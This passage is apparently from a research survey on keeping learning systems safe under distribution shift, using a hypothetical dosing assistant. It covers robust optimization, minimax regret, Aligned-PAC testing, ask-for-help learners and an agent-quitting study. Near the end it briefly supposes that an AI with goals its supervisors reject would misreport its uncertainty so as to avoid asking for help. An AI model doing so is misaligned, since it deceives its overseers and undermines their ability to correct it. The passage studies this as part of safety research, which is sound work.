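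The same argument limits the number of deaths. The total risk of the deployed steps is at most τ(T + G), so in the long run the average risk per step is at most about τ, close to the limit in the first model. The risk of a single step can be higher, up to zτ, and z grows with T.

The proof has a gap because it treats the regret bound for Exp3 as certain, while the standard result bounds only expected regret (Lazarsfeld, 2025, *Online Learning with Bandit Feedback*). The lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) list high-probability guarantees separately. A version of Exp3 with such a guarantee would probably repair the proof without changing the rate.

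The overestimates are a more serious weakness. The learner announces its exploration probabilities before the adversary sets the risks, so each overestimate has to hold for any risks the adversary then chooses. If the hospital's warning list omits the new drug, v̂ for that drug may be zero. If it is zero and the base rate is 10 percent, the learner deploys the plain arm's lethal dose nine times out of ten.

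The learner also can't overestimate everything. If it settles on a harmless arm from the start, the true values of v add up to zero. H times their sum is then zero too, so a single false alarm would violate the assumption. This part of the assumption is easy to relax, because allowing an extra total of order T^(5/6) for false alarms leaves both rates unchanged. The learner still needs someone who recognizes every serious danger in advance and rarely raises false alarms. Carey and Taylor expected such estimates to be very difficult to obtain.

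### The worst distribution in a set

Developers may not know p\* but still be confident that it lies in some set U of distributions around p. Distributionally robust optimization chooses the arm with the best payoff under the worst distribution in U:

max over arms i of [min over p\* in U of the mean payoff of i under p\*]

If p\* is in U, the arm's real payoff is at least its worst-case payoff over U. The developers' main decision is how large to make U.

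Suppose U contains every distribution whose density ratio to p is at most B. The worst of these for a given arm makes its fatal prescriptions B times as common, so an arm with reward R and catastrophe probability P has a worst-case payoff of R − BP/τ. Consider three arms for the dosing assistant, each with a reward that doesn't vary between prescriptions. The first checks for interactions, has a reward of 0.9 and kills one patient in a billion. The second checks twice, has a reward of 0.7 and kills one in ten billion. The third waits for a doctor to countersign every dose, has a reward of 0.5 and never kills a patient. With τ = 10⁻⁸, their worst-case payoffs are as follows.

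| Largest density ratio in the set | Checks once | Checks twice | Countersigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.8** | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 2 | **0.7** | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −0.1 | **0.6** | 0.5 |
| 100 | −9.1 | −0.3 | **0.5** |

A hospital that prepares for a ratio of 100 has every dose countersigned. If the new ward is just like the old one, the hospital has given up 0.3 of a possible 0.8. If it prepares for a ratio of 2 and the true ratio is 100, it gets −9.1, or about one death in ten million prescriptions. The calculation does not show which mistake is more likely.

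For these arms, preparing for a ratio of B is the same as exploring with a risk tolerance of τ/B. The shape of U matters as well as its size. If U instead contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 10⁻⁷, the worst one moves a probability of 10⁻⁷ onto each arm's fatal prescriptions. Both checking arms then lose ten points, and the hospital must have every dose countersigned.

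### Robust decisions over many steps

In a longer treatment, today's dose affects tomorrow's blood test. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the patient's current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. The robust version replaces those probabilities with a set of possible ones. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes this version in detail. It can be read as a game in which the policy maximizes reward and an opponent picks the worst probabilities from the set.

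If the opponent may choose any combination of probabilities from a general convex set, even calculating a single policy's worst case is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Most work therefore assumes rectangularity, meaning that the opponent picks the probabilities for each state separately. This allows efficient algorithms, but Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) argue in *Robust Markov Decision Process* that it can be very conservative. For example, because poor kidney function slows the removal of many drugs, a rectangular opponent can give the same patient failing kidneys when that makes one dose dangerous and healthy kidneys when that makes another dose too weak.

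Goyal and Grand-Clement instead assume that a few underlying factors determine all the transitions and that the opponent can change only those factors. In their two numerical examples, the resulting policy had a better worst case than the policy from a rectangular model and also earned more reward under the original estimates. Modelling the uncertainty badly can therefore reduce both safety and reward.

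Another option is a budget for the total deviation. *Trading Safety Versus Performance* (2015), which concerns teams of robots, sets this budget with a number Γ. At zero, every parameter equals its estimate, and at the maximum, all of them take their worst values. Suppose the checking arm fails on 20 rare drug combinations, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and any of them could become ten times as common. The arm's payoff is 0.7 if none become more common and −1.1 if all do. If the budget allows only three to become more common, the worst-case payoff is 0.43. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020), on when to move patients to intensive care, notes more generally that the choice of uncertainty set determines how conservative and how useful the model is.

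A robust policy may also have to act at random. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, either action alone might always fail, but choosing between them by coin toss succeeds half the time whatever p is. This helps if failure only means a lower reward. But if one of two doses is lethal and nobody knows which, a coin toss still kills half the patients, so the hospital needs a third option, such as calling a doctor.

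All of this assumes that the learner knows, or can find out, what happens in every state the opponent could bring about. Li, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model*, give a small example in which the first of two actions is best in the simulator, but the second has the better worst case if some of the real transition probabilities can differ from the simulator's by more than 0.02. To work this out, a learner has to know the reward in a state that the simulator never enters on its own.

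Li and colleagues gave each of four methods 20,000 interactions. Two robust methods that learned by acting in the simulator never reached the hidden state and chose badly when the possible perturbation was large. Li and colleagues' own method always found the robust action because it could query the simulator about any state. Exploration therefore has to include states that never arise in ordinary practice, which requires someone to know that those states exist.

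Larger sets also require more data. For sets based on total variation, Li and colleagues' bound on the number of samples hardly increases while the radius u is very small, then grows roughly in proportion to 1 + uD, where D is the largest number of states that can occur at any one step. The bound applies to rewards between 0 and 1. Scaling a penalty of 1/τ = 10⁸ to fit that range would multiply the number of samples by 10¹⁶, so a robust method for rare catastrophes would also need something like Carey and Taylor's cap.

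### Minimizing the worst regret

An opponent that minimizes payoff can choose cases where no policy would help. Suppose a few patients will die whatever the assistant proposes. The worst distribution consists entirely of those patients, and under it a careful arm scores no better than a careless one. An opponent that maximizes regret would ignore these patients, because no policy could have saved them, and choose patients whom a better policy would have saved.

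Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use such an opponent to address the CoinRun problem, where agents learned to run to the end of a level instead of collecting the coin. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal that usually leads to the same behavior. A situation, or level, is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than d short on the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. For the dosing assistant, the true goal might be a safe dose and the proxy goal the usual dose, and the interaction would be a distinguishing level.

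Their first theorem concerns training for average reward, with total rewards between 0 and 1. Because training is never perfect, they assume only that it finds a policy within ε of the best average. If α is at most ε, that policy may pursue the proxy goal everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it can lose more than d on every distinguishing level, for an average loss of more than βd.

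Carey and Taylor's penalty of 1/τ makes this failure less likely, except on fatal inputs whose assumed probability is below ετ.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. Suppose training finds a policy whose regret under the worst distribution of levels is within ε of the minimum. That minimum is zero, because the policy observes which level it is in and so some policy is optimal on every level. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. This bound doesn't depend on α, β or any density ratio.

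Applied to catastrophes, this would give a stronger guarantee than the original bandit theorem. Suppose that on every input some available action is risk-free and has a reward of at least zero. Then a policy whose regret is at most ε on every input has a payoff of at least −ε on every input. Its reward is at most b, so its risk on every input is at most τ(ε + b). P\* is therefore at most τ(ε + b) for any deployment distribution, as long as the opponent could have chosen every input that occurs in deployment.

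Such a policy is hard to find. To always find the level with the highest regret, an opponent must in effect search every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that developers can train on distinguishing levels and reward the true goal correctly there, though they needn't know in advance which levels these are. For the new drug, the simulator must include the drug and respond to it correctly.

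The guarantee is also weaker if the policy can't observe everything that affects which action is right. Suppose a tablet comes in two strengths and the prescription record doesn't show which. Two tablets are the right dose at the usual strength, with a reward of 1, but are lethal at double strength. One tablet is the right dose at double strength, but its reward at the usual strength is only 0.4. The safest policy always proposes one tablet. Its worst-case regret is 0.6, so even perfect training guarantees only that regret is at most 0.6.

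### Testing minimax regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three sets of simulated mazes:

- In the first, a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels and plentiful in deployment, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time on them.

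The experiments varied α, the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, and then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. With ordinary training on random levels, agents pursued the proxy goal in the first and third mazes until α reached about 10 percent. In the second maze, 1 percent was enough to prevent this.

They compared this with two methods in which an opponent keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on those. The simpler method can only reuse levels that have already appeared at random, while the other also makes small random changes to them. In the corner maze, both methods produced correct behavior at 1 percent, where ordinary training failed.

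The more flexible opponent did best when it was told the highest possible score on each level. It then prevented most of the problem in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 was a distinguishing level. Without that information, it had to use the highest score the agent had ever reached on the level. In the third maze, agents rarely reached a high score on distinguishing levels by chance, so the opponent underestimated regret on those levels and chose them too rarely. The result was worse than ordinary training. In the hospital, an opponent could likewise ignore a dangerous drug if the assistant had never found its safe dose, because the opponent would estimate no regret for that drug.

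If training contained no distinguishing levels, the simpler opponent had none to reuse. The more flexible one could still succeed, but only in versions where its changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, for example by moving the cheese. These experiments measured average scores and did not count catastrophes. They suggest that a search for regret can make a rare kind of input, such as the dangerous interaction, much more common in training. To prepare the learner for an input absent from training, such as the new drug, the opponent must be able to generate it.

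### A distribution over requirements

Developers can also list what they want from a policy instead of predicting its inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, build a theory around such lists, which they call Aligned-PAC learning. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard framework for guarantees about learning from random examples.) A requirement consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of inputs and a threshold θ for the acceptable average loss. The learner draws requirements from a larger population and tries to find a policy h that minimizes

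Pr[average of ℓ(h, x) over inputs x from D > θ]

where the probability is over requirements drawn from that population.

The main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate people. In the average loss, a small improvement on wide, empty roads can outweigh a terrible response to a rare hazard. Separate requirements give the hazard its own threshold and its own distribution, in which it is common. Driving better than required on ordinary roads then can't make up for hitting a pedestrian. In the hospital, each dangerous interaction could have its own requirement. D would then serve the same purpose as the guessed risk distribution in the bandit model, and it has the same weakness, since someone has to know which dangers to look for.

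A policy may meet the requirements it trained on and fail others. To measure this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua first score each requirement by the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold, with all losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. The misalignment gap is the mean score over the whole population minus the mean score over the training requirements. To estimate it within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

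N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε²

fresh requirements, with 1/ε examples for each, and to test the same number of draws from the training requirements. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples in total. A cleverer estimator reduces the growth in the number of examples from 1/ε³ to 1/ε². Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the number of fresh requirements must grow like 1/ε² in the worst case, even if testers could learn each score exactly.

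The squared score suits ordinary faults better than catastrophes. A policy that exceeds every threshold by 0.3 has a mean score of only 0.09, which is within the tolerated error. An excess of 10⁻⁴ would be 10,000 times too high for the dosing assistant, but its score is only 10⁻⁸.

Their pass-or-fail test is more useful here and needs less data. Testers draw 2 ln(1/δ)/ε fresh requirements and accept the policy only if its average test loss stays within the threshold on every requirement. If the policy violates more than a fraction ε of the population's requirements by more than a margin γ, it passes with probability at most δ. For ε = γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the test takes 60 requirements with 35 examples each. This is close to the rule of three applied to requirements instead of inputs, but it takes twice as many requirements because a few examples reveal a violation only about half the time.

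Suppose the hospital writes one requirement for each of its 499,500 pairs of medicines. After the assistant has passed 60 of them, it could still be dangerous on nearly 50,000 pairs. Ruling out even one dangerous pair would take about three million random draws, so testing every pair would be quicker. The share of violated requirements also doesn't limit the catastrophe probability. Even if the assistant violates only one requirement, the pair it concerns could make up 1 percent of the new ward's prescriptions.

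As with the rule of three, the developers must fix the policy before the test. If the assistant fails and they retrain it on that failure, they need fresh requirements for the next test.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a way to train a policy that meets all the requirements in its training set. Each round trains a model, then gives more weight to the requirements that model violates. The final policy picks one of these models at random each time it acts. For 1,000 requirements and a margin of 0.1, the theorem's guarantee requires training about 32,000 models. This number grows with the inverse square of the margin, which can't be larger than the smallest threshold, so a requirement that allows only a 1 percent failure rate would raise it to more than three million. They don't establish when a policy that meets its training requirements will also meet new ones, so developers have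 to rely on the test.

The theory does not cover requirements outside the population. If no requirement mentions the new drug, the assistant can pass any number of tests and still kill the first patient who receives the drug. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen distribution of requirements, and that many near-duplicate requirements may leave important aspects of a task uncovered. They suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements and look for missing ones, but warn that it may share blind spots with the system under test. For example, if both were trained on medical texts that predate the drug, both might lack the information that the usual dose is lethal.

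## Can a learner stay safe by recognising unfamiliar inputs?

A pharmacist who receives a prescription for an unfamiliar drug can ask a colleague instead of guessing the dose, even if nobody predicted the drug would arrive. A learner could follow the same policy by acting only on inputs close to those it already understands, and otherwise asking for help, abstaining or falling back on a safe action.

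Benjamin Plaut, who developed several versions of this idea at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks developers should accept that inputs will change and build systems that notice unfamiliar ones and ask for help. He argues for this by ruling out the alternatives. Developers can't train a system on every situation, because the world keeps changing. They also can't expect it to generalise correctly every time, because some new situations are ambiguous. In his example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be bad, good or unimportant, and the robot's training is consistent with all three. Constant human supervision would be slow and expensive, and an AI supervisor could make the same kind of mistake as the system it supervises.

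### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues made this a problem in learning theory. Their model has no exploration phase, so the learner acts for T rounds and every catastrophe is real. In each round it sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, a trusted source that tells it what to do. The payoff μₜ(x,y) is the probability that action y on input x causes no catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product

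μ₁(x₁,y₁) × μ₂(x₂,y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T,y_T)

Regret is the logarithm of the chance of avoiding catastrophe under the mentor's actions minus the logarithm of that chance under the learner's. A regret of 0.1 means the learner's chance is about 10 percent lower than the mentor's.

Plaut and colleagues require the learner's total regret to shrink towards zero, whereas learning theorists usually require this only of the average regret per round. The usual requirement is too weak here. Suppose the dosing assistant adds a 1/√T risk of death to each of T prescriptions. The average risk shrinks as T grows, but the expected number of extra deaths is √T, or a thousand in a million prescriptions. Because a learner that always asks for help is no use, Plaut and colleagues also require the share of rounds in which it asks to shrink towards zero.

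The learner never observes the payoffs, since in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. Everything it learns comes from the mentor. To use an answer more than once, it relies on an assumption called local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action on input x, then for every pair of inputs

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Reusing the mentor's action from a similar input adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two inputs. For example, if a doctor ignored a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore an otherwise identical spot of 3.1 mm.

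### Why the learner may have to keep asking

Local generalization alone is not enough. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues draw every input uniformly at random from the interval between 0 and 1, so there is no distribution shift. They cut the interval into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action's risk rises from zero at the section's edges to L/(2f) in the middle, the steepest rise local generalization allows, and averages L/(4f). The safe action in one section gives no information about the safe action in any other.

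A learner that asks far fewer than f questions has to guess in most sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Its regret is then about

(T/2) × L/(4f) = LT/(8f)

If the learner asks Q questions over T rounds, the proof sets f to about √(QT), and the regret grows like L√(T/Q). The regret therefore has no upper limit if Q/T, the share of rounds with a question, shrinks towards zero.

Suppose L is 1 and the learner may ask 10,000 questions about 100 million inputs. There are then a million sections, and it knows the safe action in at most 10,000 of them. A wrong action has an average risk of only one in four million, but the learner takes about 50 million wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million, even though the mentor never causes one. In the worst case, a learner must therefore keep asking about a fixed share of its inputs or, in a long enough run,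 almost certainly cause a catastrophe. (The formula for this corollary in the paper takes the best case where it needs the worst, but the accompanying text is correct.)

### Asking less over time

The proof relies on a mentor whose policy becomes more complicated as T grows. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless.

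1. With a small probability, the learner asks the mentor regardless of the input, and lowers the weight of every policy in the class that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action.
3. The learner looks through the answers it has stored for the nearest input on which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that input is more than a distance r away, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
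4. If the input is close enough, the learner takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the learner disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits the added risk of each disagreement to Lr. The algorithm needs both, because without the distance check any of the learner's few mistakes could be fatal, and without the weights the learner could add a risk of Lr in every round.

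The distance r shrinks as T grows. If n numbers describe each input, the total regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table applies these rates to 100 million prescriptions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing each prescription | Share that goes to the mentor | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 0.002 |
| 2 | 16 percent | 0.025 |
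| 10 | 65 percent | 0.42 |

With ten numbers, the mentor's share would fall to 1 percent only after about 10⁸⁴ prescriptions. These rates come from upper bounds, and the learner might need to ask far fewer questions in a ward with similar patients. Still, the theorem mainly shows that a learner can become independent without causing a catastrophe, and doesn't guarantee that this will happen soon.

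This learner handles the new drug better than the methods that depend on a guess about deployment. If the drug's first prescription is far from every stored input, the learner asks, and nobody has to list the drug in advance or estimate how common it is.

The stronger tablets remain a problem because the prescription record looks the same as before, so its distance to a stored input may be zero. In the model, payoffs can change from round to round, but the mentor's policy must stay fixed. If the mentor sees only the record and proposes the old dose, the patient dies even though the learner is as safe as the mentor. If the mentor learns of the new strength and changes the dose, the policy is no longer fixed and the guarantee doesn't apply.

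### A density ratio in another form

The guarantee holds under either of two conditions. The first is that the policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when some policy in the class is always right. The guarantee then holds whatever inputs the adversary chooses. But some very simple classes have an infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose each policy gives the full dose to patients below a certain age, and age can take any value. The adversary can always pick a patient whose age is halfway between that of the oldest patient known to need the full dose and that of the youngest known to need less, so it can force mistakes forever.

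The second condition asks only for a finite VC dimension, which this class has, but it restricts the inputs. Each round's distribution D must be σ-smooth, which means that for every set S of inputs

D(S) ≤ U(S)/σ

where U is the uniform distribution. For a set with a single input, this becomes D(x)/U(x) ≤ 1/σ. Smoothness is therefore a bound on the density ratio, with B = 1/σ and the uniform distribution in place of p.

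Smoothness is easier to satisfy than a bound on p\*/p in one respect, because the uniform distribution gives some probability to every input that the record can express, including rare and new ones. The input distribution can also change every round in response to the learner, as long as it stays smooth, and the learner doesn't need to know σ. However, the regret bound is proportional to 1/σ. If one of the hospital's 499,500 pairs of medicines makes up 1 percent of prescriptions, 1/σ is at least about 5,000. An attacker who submits the same pair every time raises it to 499,500. A longer run can make up for a larger 1/σ, because the rest of the regret bound shrinks with T, but nothing makes up for a larger B in the bound P\* ≤ BP.

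### When one mistake changes everything after it

The first model compares the learner with the mentor on the inputs the learner meets. A learner could therefore put a patient in a condition where every dose is dangerous and still score well, because the mentor would do no better from there.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the mentor and the learner start from the same state and then move through different states. The learner has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, it is never reset, and some states may be impossible to leave. It cannot do this without help, because if one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, it has no way to tell which is which.

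The extension needs local generalization for transitions too. If the learner borrows the mentor's action from a similar state, the total variation distance between the resulting next-state distribution and the one the mentor's own action would produce must be at most L times the distance between the two states. The results also allow any fixed baseline distribution in the smoothness condition, so p could replace the uniform distribution.

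The main step of the proof treats a departure from the mentor's path as the catastrophe. Suppose the learner's total chance of departing is R. A departure can cost at most one unit of reward in each of the T steps, so the expected loss is at most about TR, or R per step. An algorithm that drives R towards zero therefore also drives the average loss towards zero. (A separate term covers mistakes that cost reward without changing the path.)

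When ten numbers describe each state, both the average loss and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question shrink like T^(−1/22), again ignoring constants and logarithms. After 100 million steps, T^(−1/22) is still 0.43. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly improve the bounds. An exploration phase could supply such data by having the mentor answer questions about simulated patients. In deployment, the learner would then ask only about patients unlike any of the simulated ones.

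### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may not be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* instead lets the learner abstain, which always earns zero. For each input, the learner chooses between abstaining and following an existing policy that works well on ordinary inputs. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. An input's distance from a central point measures how unfamiliar it is. The policy earns a positive reward at that point, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

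Caution is necessary in this model because a learner that always follows the policy on the first input can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. But caution can't solve every case. Suppose all the inputs are at distance T. The policy might earn 1 on each of them or lose about LT on each, and the learner can find out only by trying it. One failed trial loses about L times as much as the whole run could earn, while a learner that never tries may give up all of that reward, so no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks towards zero.

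The proposed algorithm always abstains beyond a distance of about ln T. It divides the region within that distance into small cubes. In each cube, it follows the policy until the evidence shows that the policy does harm there, and then abstains permanently in that cube. For any fixed input distribution, the average regret shrinks towards zero.

Staying safe by recognising unfamiliar inputs requires stronger assumptions than asking a mentor. The inputs must come independently from one fixed distribution, the learner must know L, and abstaining must always be safe. The guarantee is also weaker, because the total regret can keep growing. The learner finds harmful cubes by doing some harm in them, which is acceptable only if no single mistake there is too harmful. In 100 million rounds, ln T is about 18, so a mistake inside the region loses at most about 18L units of reward. A death reduces the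 dosing assistant's reward by 10⁸ units. To allow for deaths inside the region, L would have to be more than five million, and the regret bound grows with L.

Sarah Liaw and Plaut acknowledge a related limitation in their paper. In their model, a long enough run can make up for any loss, so the model describes death poorly.

### Refusing where the rules disagree

PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs neither a mentor nor a measure of similarity. The learner receives labelled inputs from a training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q, which can be anything. It then chooses a classifier and a set of inputs on which it will refuse to answer. With high probability, it meets two conditions:

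- An input from Q has at most a probability ε of getting a wrong answer.
- An input from P has at most a probability ε of getting a refusal.

The learner picks a rule that fits the training data, then looks for other rules that fit nearly as well but disagree with it on many test inputs. It refuses to answer where they disagree. Suppose two available rules both fit the old ward's records, but one calls the new drug safe and the other calls it dangerous. The learner can then refuse to answer for patients on that drug, once the drug is common enough among the test inputs. Refusing individual inputs is more precise than the test in Klivans and colleagues' model, which accepts or rejects a whole ward at once.

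The total variation distance (TV) is useful for bounding refusals, although it was nearly useless for bounding catastrophes. The learner refuses at most a share ε of inputs from P, so it refuses at most a share ε + TV of inputs from Q. If the total variation distance between the two wards is 1 percent and ε is 0.1 percent, at most 1.1 percent of the new ward's prescriptions need a doctor.

But ε also bounds the rate of wrong answers, any of which could be lethal, so ε must be very small. The number of examples needed grows like d/ε², where d is the VC dimension. For d = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁸, that is about 10¹⁷ examples. PQ learning also assumes that one rule in the class is correct in both settings, so it doesn't cover the case of the stronger tablets.

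### Do detectors notice what matters?

Plaut's algorithms need only the distance to the nearest stored input, and any way of describing inputs works if inputs with similar descriptions have similar risks. This condition is hard to meet because a prescription with a dangerous drug interaction may differ from a harmless one in a single field. If the risk jumps from zero to one over a distance of 0.01, L must be at least 100. Plaut and colleagues think that recognizing an unfamiliar input is easier than constructing a suitable description. They leave open whether standard detectors measure the right kind of distance.

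*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several detectors on an agent in CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, served as the mentor. The researchers ran the first agent on 1,000 levels and compared the detectors by how often it got the coin when the mentor helped with a given share of steps.

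The first rule had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. All five versions of this rule beat having no help. But the agent asked mostly when it reached the wall at the far right, after it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was what had changed since training.

A standard anomaly detector did somewhat better, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw image. Asking the mentor for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the rules based on uncertainty and roughly matched the anomaly detector. The researchers suspect that random questions worked because they came earlier in the level, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

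To see how much better a detector could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two directly on the new levels, which developers normally couldn't do. Both did far better than requesting help at random. The detector that used the raw image triggered help requests on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that used the agent's internal representation triggered fewer requests with the coin present (6.1 percent of steps) than without it (13.4 percent), and had learned to request help near ledges. This suggests that the agent's representation left out the coin, since the agent could succeed in training without it. A detector that relied on that representation therefore couldn't detect that the coin had moved.

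Plaut reports that in follow-up experiments on CoinRun and a maze game, elaborate detectors again did poorly. They did worse than a simple rule of asking for help when a level has gone on for a while without success. That rule is sensible in a game where missing a coin only wastes time, but it would not help the dosing assistant, because proposing a lethal dose takes no longer than proposing a safe one.

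### Letting language-model agents quit

Language models may recognise danger better than game-playing agents, because their training text describes many kinds of it. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on 12 models from 2024 and 2025 would stop if they had permission. The agents worked through 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Each instruction was harmless but left out something important. In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

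Bonagiri and colleagues told agents in one prompt only that they could quit, and in a stronger prompt that they must quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, the first prompt raised safety by 0.17, and the stronger prompt raised it by 0.40 while lowering helpfulness by only 0.03. The researchers conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that developers can overcome with explicit instructions.

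The averages hide large differences. The table shows four of the models before and after the stronger prompt.

| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72 percent | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58 percent | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12 percent | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 percent | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

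Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. The six open models gained only 0.15 in safety, and most of them rarely quit. Their helpfulness rose slightly, so the overall average understates how much helpfulness fell in the models that responded to the prompt.

The scoring also favors quitting. An agent gets full marks for safety if it takes no risky step, so it can earn a 3 by quitting at once. If every quit by Claude 4 Sonnet had earned a 3, the tasks it didn't quit would have averaged only 0.2, so either those tasks went very badly or some of the quits came after a risky step. Because all 144 tasks were risky by design, the study didn't measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work. The prompt still seems worth using, since it takes almost no effort to add, but the results don't show that agents can reliably tell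 dangerous tasks from safe ones.

### When asking is not an option

Waiting is sometimes dangerous too. Plaut accepts that some situations require risks, but argues that a supervisor should decide whether to take them. Until the supervisor answers, the system should do nothing or follow a fallback policy. This works for most prescriptions, but not for an urgent injection when no doctor is free. Developers would need to prepare a fallback for such cases before deployment, which requires some of the foresight that asking for help was meant to make unnecessary.

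Mentors may also be scarce. If 5 percent of 100 million prescriptions go to a doctor and each takes a minute to check, the work takes more than 40 years of full-time labour. Checking every prescription would take twenty times as long, and Plaut argues that one person can supervise many more systems if the systems flag the cases where they need help. He also argues that nobody should deploy a system for high-stakes uses unless people can at least partly supervise it. He expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to deploy unsupervised systems anyway, which is one reason he also studies learners without a mentor.

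A system might also avoid asking because it has goals that its supervisors would reject. Plaut agrees that such a system would probably misreport its uncertainty. He wants developers to use his approach in training, to produce a system that is uncertain about its own objective and therefore has a reason to ask. He doesn't intend it as a way to catch a system with bad goals after deployment.

In the theorems, the learner asks for help according to a fixed rule that it can't override. A language model has to learn when to ask, or follow a prompt that tells it to, and either could fail on unfamiliar inputs like any other behavior. A separate detector could force the model to stop whether or not it asked for help, but the detector would have to detect the shift on its own. The CoinRun results suggest that the detector shouldn't rely only on the model's learned representations.
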